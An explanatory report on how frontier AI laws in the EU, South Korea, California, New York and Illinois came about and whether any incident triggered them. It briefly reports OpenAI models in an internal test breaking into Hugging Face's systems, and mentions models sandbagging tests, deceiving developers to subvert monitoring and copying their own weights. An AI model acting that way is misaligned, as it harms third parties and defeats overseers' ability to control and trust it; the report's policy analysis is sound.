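# Frontier AI laws passed without a triggering incident

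## Which laws are these, and what would count as a triggering incident?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies building the most capable general AI models in order to prevent severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Between 2024 and mid-2026, the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois each passed such a law, in some cases as part of a wider statute on AI. The laws mostly require developers to plan how they will manage these risks and to tell a public authority how they are managing them or when something has gone badly wrong.

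The timing of these laws is unusual, because safety law, at least in the United States, has a reputation for following disasters. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal Natural Resources and Environment, lists several examples. Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme after the discovery of contamination at Love Canal, a right-to-know law on dangerous chemicals after the disaster at Bhopal in India, and new rules on oil spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. On the usual account, no frontier model had caused a comparable disaster when the AI laws passed. That would make them anticipatory laws, meaning that lawmakers justified them mainly by harm they expected but had not yet seen.

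South Korea is the extreme case. When its law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the law's frontier safety duties (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

Whether the AI laws break the pattern depends on what counts as an incident and on which date is treated as the start of each law.

### The five laws

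All five laws use training compute to pick out the most advanced models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is just over the threshold of 10^26 that South Korea and the three US states set. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. The European Commission cites an estimate that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros.

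A frontier model, in ordinary speech, is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. California's law, SB 53, defines it more exactly as a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The EU's term "general-purpose AI model" covers any model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream products, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Many models far behind the frontier qualify, so the heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this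 class. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes.

| Jurisdiction | Final passage or signature | Who is covered | Core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Published 12 July 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carry systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | For systemic-risk models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
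| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Passed 26 December 2024 | For the frontier duties: operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Plan for risks across the system's life, protect users, report to the science ministry |
| California (SB 53) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties reserved for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report critical safety incidents |
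| New York (RAISE Act) | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" | File disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Same compute and revenue lines as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party |

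The frontier AI framework in the California row is a public document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into ones the public can monitor and the state can enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same three elements in all the state laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main addition in Illinois is the audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state had required one. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, goes further and calls the three statutes "essentially a national framework".

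The AI Act took effect in stages. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 1 August 2024 as the date it entered into force and 2 August 2025 as the date its rules on general-purpose models began to apply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

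South Korea's National Assembly voted on the AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives an enactment date of 21 January 2025. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) traces the compute threshold to a later ministry notice on the decree that implements the Act.

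New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, covers the amendment process through March 2026. The final version applies from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes the duties the law imposes.

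Whether an incident could have prompted a law depends on when the law was voted on and signed, not on when it became enforceable. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This happened weeks before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, but two years after the EU adopted it.

### How a disaster becomes a law

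A standard account in political science of why governments take up some problems and ignore others comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book, which was based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials draft and refine proposals, often for years and with no immediate prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood.

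Major change becomes possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a book on the framework, stress that it is brief. Policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and push it when the window opens. Their preparation matters because attention usually shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close with nothing adopted.

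A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the policy agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in the 1990s, drawing on the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. His definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, and that do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

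The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the textbook case of a triggering incident. The tanker struck a reef on 24 March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. Less than seventeen months later, on 3 August 1990, the House approved the final text of the Oil Pollution Act by 360 votes to 0 (Voteview, *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671*, 1990). The Act made those responsible for a spill liable for the clean-up and the damage, and set up a compensation fund. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains that it also required the Coast Guard to strengthen its rules for tankers and their owners. In Kingdon's terms, the spill supplied the problem and transformed the politics of an existing argument.

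Disasters do not reliably produce laws. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change policy, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to open policy windows because experience has to accumulate. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) reviews work suggesting that an event's effect depends on how clear its causes are and whether organized groups are ready to use the moment. Later scholars also distinguish between a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted, and a bill can reach the agenda without becoming law.

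A law does not need a disaster either. Kingdon's problem stream also contains indicators, meaning statistics and other measures of a worsening condition, and feedback from existing programmes. Research on emerging diseases has relied mostly on indicators to explain why governments pay attention, because outbreaks tend to build over weeks or months. Policy entrepreneurs can sometimes open a policy window themselves. The theory therefore allows for frontier AI laws without a catastrophe, but it implies that something else had to open the window.

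### A test for triggering incidents

A triggering incident is a realized harm or near miss, of the kind a law addresses, that comes before the law and helps lawmakers justify it. An event has to meet three conditions:

1. It came before the law.
2. It involved the kind of harm the law addresses.
3. Lawmakers cited it as a reason to act.

The Exxon Valdez accident clearly meets these criteria. It happened before Congress voted on the Oil Pollution Act, it was an oil spill, and the Act has a separate title on Prince William Sound, where the ship ran aground.

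With AI the second condition takes more work, because "AI harm" can mean anything from a biased hiring tool to a pandemic. SB 53 is precise here. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

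- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats this definition almost word for word. The condition concerns the kind of harm, not its size. A model that hacked a hospital on its own and did $1 million of damage would satisfy it, even though that is a thousandth of California's damage threshold. A chatbot that gave bad tax advice would not, no matter how much money its users lost. The EU's category is looser, which leaves more room to argue over which events belong. The Commission's guidelines, in the copy PPC Land (2025) published, describe systemic risks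 as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market.

Readers can check the third condition in a law's findings, committee papers and speeches. But these show how lawmakers justified the law, which may differ from their reasons for supporting it. A senator can cite an accident that changed no votes, or act on one and never mention it. None of the sixteen findings that open SB 53 names an accident. They refer to an expert report to the governor, testimony at hearings, and "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". This is strong evidence that the law was anticipatory, though a bill's supporters can cite events that never reach its text.

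People often call four different things AI incidents. In a *harm*, someone suffers injury or loss. In a *near miss*, a dangerous process begins in the real world, but luck or a safeguard limits the damage. For example, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to major reforms at the US nuclear regulator. A *laboratory finding* shows under controlled conditions that a system can behave dangerously, as when researchers catch a model deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. A *new capability* is something earlier models could not do, and it may appear without anything going wrong.

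Only a harm or a near miss can be a triggering incident. If research findings also counted, the term would cover nearly every law on a technical subject, since almost all of them draw on some research. A laboratory test that reaches real systems outside the laboratory, as happened at Hugging Face, is harder to classify.

The state laws have their own definition of an incident, which excludes most near misses. SB 53 and the Illinois bill list four types of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Three require that harm has already happened: injury or death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), injury or death after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided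 that this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

### Warning shots

Writers on AI risk more often use the term "warning shot", meaning an event that makes a larger future danger credible to decision-makers while there is still time to act. They disagree about whether it has to hurt anyone. Many who write about existential risk use the term only for an actual global catastrophe that alarms people and so makes a worse one less likely. They call anything milder a "warning sign".

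The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, takes the broad view. It counts both real harm, such as the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear plant explosion, and evidence of potential harm, such as the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole. More tentatively, it also counts demonstrations of capability. On that view, the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 was arguably an early warning shot. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and The Option Space connects its release to amendments to the EU AI Act and the founding of AI safety institutes in several countries.

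Whether the laws in the table followed a warning shot depends largely on how the term is defined. If a startling product launch counts, all five did, and the AI Act changed partly in response to one. If the term requires a catastrophe, none did. But people who expect a warning shot to bring about regulation usually have in mind a disaster that settles the debate over regulation, and the success of a popular chatbot is poor evidence of what effect a disaster would have.

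An event can also be a triggering incident without being a warning shot, or the reverse. The Exxon Valdez spill triggered a law but didn't point to any danger greater than more oil spills. A laboratory finding could be a warning shot in the broad sense if it persuaded a legislature that something far worse was coming, even though nothing had yet gone wrong outside the laboratory.

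## How did the EU come to regulate general-purpose AI models?

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models are one chapter of a much larger law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and its proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. Work on the Act was well advanced when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The final version, published in July 2024, did include such duties, and a common explanation for the change is ChatGPT. Dated drafts survive from almost every stage in between, so readers can check which rules predate ChatGPT.

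A Commission proposal becomes law only when the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected European Parliament agree on a text. Each settles its own position first. Negotiators from all three institutions then look for a compromise in meetings called trilogues. The country holding the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, does the drafting.

### A law about uses

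The Commission treated AI much as EU law treats machinery or toys. McCann FitzGerald's *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation* explains that the proposal assigned risk by a system's proposed use. Software for marking exams or sorting job applications counted as high-risk, so its provider had to meet requirements on data, documentation and accuracy. One of the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) tied the high-risk label to a system's "intended purpose".

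A large language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may never learn how it is used. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, resolved this difficulty in the developers' favour. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report dated 22 November, justifies this on the grounds that other companies could build a general-purpose system into their own products, and its developer might have little or no influence over whether those products complied with the law.

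A week later, Slovenia added an Article 52a to a Council of the EU draft dated 29 November 2021. Under this article, selling a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. According to the recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Whoever later gave the system a purpose would become responsible for it. For example, if a software company built a hospital triage tool on a language model, that company would carry all the duties instead of the model's developer.

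General-purpose AI therefore entered the negotiations a year before ChatGPT, but as an exemption.

### Binding duties before ChatGPT

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. A general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The developer would also have to give companies building on the system the information they needed to comply.

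France's stated aim was a "fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". This concerned how to divide compliance work among companies and had little to do with catastrophe. The draft also had broad exemptions. Its duties did not apply to small and medium-sized companies, or to developers of any size that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith.

The Czech presidency then softened the French text so that the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them through an implementing act (a piece of secondary legislation). The Commission would first carry out a consultation and an impact assessment, and would have eighteen months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt the implementing act.

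According to the Council of the EU's note of 25 November 2022, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this version on 18 November and sent it to the ministers without changes. The ministers adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December. Although that was six days after ChatGPT's public release, the text was written before the release, and the ambassadors had approved it twelve days before.

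Industry lobbying on these provisions also began before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and argued against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' confederation, welcomed the Council's handling of the definition of AI but said it was still "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

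### Parliament turns to models

Parliament was slower than the Council. Its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had published a draft report in April 2022, but the committees did not vote until May 2023. ChatGPT was therefore released after the Council had finished its position and while Parliament was still writing its own. This allows a rough comparison of two positions on the same proposal, one finished before the release and one after.

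The Council's version regulated general-purpose *systems* because they might be put to high-risk uses, while Parliament's regulated the underlying *models*, whatever their eventual use. Parliament called these foundation models and defined them as models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this "perhaps the most significant change" from the earlier drafts. Parliament's Article 28b would require developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database.

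The European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, which announced the committee vote of 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions, promised rules for "foundation models like GPT". The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The first trilogue took place the same day.

Parliament often asks more of technology companies than the national governments do, so their positions would probably have differed somewhat even without ChatGPT. But the switch from regulating systems to regulating models was a change of approach, and its timing fits ChatGPT's release well.

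### The open letters

The Option Space counts the open letters of 2023, with their thousands of signatures, among the ways campaigners used the opportunity that ChatGPT created. Two matter most for Europe. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

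Benifei and Tudorache had circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI about a week before the March letter appeared, so the letter did not start Parliament's work on foundation models. It may still have strengthened their case. In April, they and ten other members of Parliament published a reply in which they distanced themselves from the letter's more alarming passages, accepted its core message and promised rules tailored to foundation models within the AI Act.

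The May statement is more likely to have influenced the stricter rules that came later. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted it in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023. Five weeks later, the Council's presidency proposed a separate set of duties for the most capable models. Her speech shows that the warning had reached the top of the Commission, but the EU might have adopted the stricter rules without it.

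Civil society groups and researchers who disagreed sharply about which dangers mattered could support the same chapter of the Act. The Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose systems since 2021, well before its 2023 open letter. In April 2023, more than fifty researchers and organizations, many of them better known for work on discrimination and labour than on extinction, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI.

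### The systemic-risk tier

The Council of the EU's 2022 position contained nothing like a special category for the most capable models. That idea took shape in a Council note of 17 October 2023, in which Spain, then holding the presidency, looked for common ground with Parliament. Under this approach, basic transparency duties would apply to all foundation models, and "very capable foundation models" would face further requirements, including tests by outside specialists and checks by independent auditors.

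The note defines these as models that can do more than any existing one, in ways that experts may not yet fully understand. Its examples of what might go wrong are a risk to life or public health at large and massive disinformation. The presidency cited no accident in its discussion of foundation models. It argued that models were becoming more capable, that nobody had reliable tools to predict or measure what they would be able to do, and that training compute was the best available proxy for capability. It proposed a compute threshold matching the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025, but acknowledged that the research behind this proxy was very recent and covered only language models.

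In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, because that was where the risk lay. This position was close to the Commission's original logic, and it also suited their companies. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against the rules for foundation models, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. That June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus had signed an open letter against Parliament's draft.

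The Spanish presidency's next version, in a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, was lighter. Spain described it as containing "only very limited obligations" and relying on codes of practice. It no longer required developers to use outside testers and independent auditors. It kept the special tier, now called systemic risk, and added a duty for developers in that tier to report serious incidents.

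| | October 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Level expected of the strongest models of 2024–25 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Number of users | Separate duties for systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | 10,000 business users bring a model into the tier | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
| Testing | Outside testers vetted by a new AI Office | Evaluation by the developer, for all general-purpose models | Evaluation, with adversarial testing, for systemic-risk models only |
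| Serious incidents | No duty listed for models | Report to the Commission | Report to the AI Office |
| Role of codes | Voluntary supplement | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance |

The negotiators reached their deal on 9 December. By then they had cut the compute threshold from November's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower threshold covered GPT-4, while the higher one would probably have covered no model on the market at the time. Open-source developers won partial relief. The draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, already exempted open models from much of the Act but kept the systemic-risk duties for them.

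According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and the two signed it on 13 June.

### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

General-purpose AI was on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia had drafted an article on it a year earlier. France drafted the first binding duties in May 2022, and the ambassadors accepted a weaker version before the release.

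If OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT and the Council's 2022 text had become law on 1 August 2024, as the real Act did, the Commission would have had until 1 February 2026 to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Europe would still have regulated the developers of large language models. But the rules would have concerned uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a developer could have avoided them by excluding such uses in good faith. The rules would have had no compute threshold and no special category for the most capable models.

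ChatGPT's influence is easiest to see in Parliament's shift to models in the first half of 2023. Its influence on the systemic-risk tier is harder to trace. In the eleven months between ChatGPT's release and the October note, OpenAI released GPT-4, the open letters appeared, and the UK began preparing an international summit on AI safety. The presidency was following these developments, since the October note mentions a British proposal for an international testing framework. ChatGPT probably prompted much of this activity, but the tier also depended on the people who turned general alarm into a specific rule.

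ChatGPT introduced the public to a new capability, but it was not a triggering incident in the sense of a harm or near miss. It changed the politics of a bill whose drafters had already identified general-purpose AI as a problem.

### The rules as enacted

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) places four duties on providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
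- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its limits and comply with the Act;
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source developers escape the first two unless their model carries systemic risk.

A model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are difficult to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include a model's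 size, test results and number of users. These criteria are in Annex XIII, which EU-OSHA (2024) lists among the Act's annexes.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties. They must evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

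The Commission's 2021 proposal already required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the Council's 2022 position defined such an incident as one leading to, for example, a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In late 2023, negotiators extended this reporting duty to models.

The recitals justify these rules by the harm that models could cause. They support duties for systemic-risk models "considering their potential significantly negative effects" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 110 of the Regulation defines the relevant dangers as "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", including major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It also lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment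 with human intent". It cites "international approaches" as the authority for these concerns and refers to no past event.

The most important phrase legally is "actual or reasonably foreseeable". It lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, and a developer can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody has been hurt yet. But the danger must be foreseeable on some reasonable basis, so people can still dispute what counts as evidence.

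### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how they can do so. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers must show it another way.

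Two of the three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework for judging whether a risk is acceptable. For each model, it must then consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model for the relevant abilities and compares the results with its own criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it reports its findings to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these rules.

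The Code also turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, so the five-day deadline covers an event that had never happened outside experiments when the Code was written.

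The Code brought back some of what the negotiators dropped in November 2023. The October note had proposed mandatory testing by outsiders, and the Code commits signatories to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding rules, but the Code spells out binding rules in much more detail than the October note had.

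The Code applies only to companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the regulator can't require it to use the Code's methods.

### Why a bill in progress needs less of a shock

The Commission had put AI on the EU's agenda in 2021 to keep products safe, protect fundamental rights and give the single European market one set of rules, so it did not take a disaster to draw lawmakers' attention to AI. When ChatGPT made language models famous, lawmakers were already working on a bill, with staff who knew it and a negotiation scheduled.

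A separate law for frontier AI would have been slow to pass. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, and the AI Act took almost 39 months from proposal to publication. At that pace, a law proposed in January 2023 would have been published in the spring of 2026. Lawmakers instead added a chapter to the existing bill and reached a deal in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

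Governments also find it harder to stop rules in a bill already under negotiation than a new proposal, which they can usually delay. Both the Council and Parliament had already adopted positions that included some duties for general-purpose AI, so the negotiators were bound to agree on something, and they wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024. France, Germany and Italy hold nearly half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries. Even with a fourth, they would have had to risk losing the entire Act, including parts they wanted, after spending more than two years on it.

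Legislating this quickly had drawbacks, since the negotiators moved the central threshold by a factor of ten in less than two weeks and left the hardest questions to a code of practice that had not yet been written. Opponents can also change a bill while it is under negotiation, as the retreat between October and November 2023 shows, and the EU later reopened the Act itself with its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The route also depends on a suitable bill already being in progress. Europe had one because the Commission had set out to regulate things like exam-marking software and facial recognition. Nobody knows whether the Commission would have begun a law on catastrophic risk alone without something going wrong first.

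## Why did California pass SB 53 a year after SB 1047 was vetoed?

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. No AI disaster happened between the veto and the signing, so comparing the two bills is useful for finding what else changed Newsom's decision.

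The legislature's position changed much less than the governor's. In August 2024 the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final votes on SB 53 as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Both chambers were thus willing to regulate frontier models in 2024, on tougher terms than those that became law. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the Assembly vote on SB 1047 was six short of that.

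### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. It would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

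SB 1047 would have required the developer to test, before release, whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that went well beyond transparency.

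The bill also had strong enforcement. From 2026, developers would have needed a yearly audit by an independent auditor. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could sue them over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million, before any damages. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved changes to the compute threshold, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

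SB 1047's compute threshold came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The bill used the same number and phrase. It also used the order's description of a large computing cluster, as machines joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second and able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 kept the same number.

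### The fight and the veto

An early version of SB 1047 was even stricter. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, it would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Proving that a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous ability is very hard, because testers who fail to find one may just not have tried hard enough. The final text required reasonable care instead.

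This concession did not calm the opposition. The first Senate vote was 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By the end of August, the number of no votes had risen to nine. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the bill as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that session.

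OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who runs its rival xAI, supported it, as did some Hollywood figures, according to Digital Trends. Anthropic gave it cautious support. Politicians did not split along party lines. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, and other members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, though it came from their own party. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* quotes them calling it "well intentioned but ill-informed".

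In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Governor Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. And he would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of what models could do and how fast that was changing.

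Answering these objections would require different changes to the law. It should cover more developers if small models are dangerous, but fewer uses if it over-regulates harmless uses of large models. Newsom also didn't specify what finding would have satisfied him. In a statement published by his Senate office, Wiener replied that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill.

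Heavy lobbying may have mattered as much to Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as the public reasons in his veto message. Still, the message committed him in writing to the view that the state should act before a catastrophe and that what it lacked was expert evidence.

### From a working group to a second bill

Newsom began seeking that evidence on the day of the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three people to help lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had criticised SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*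 notes, so opponents could not easily dismiss the group as a front for the bill's supporters.

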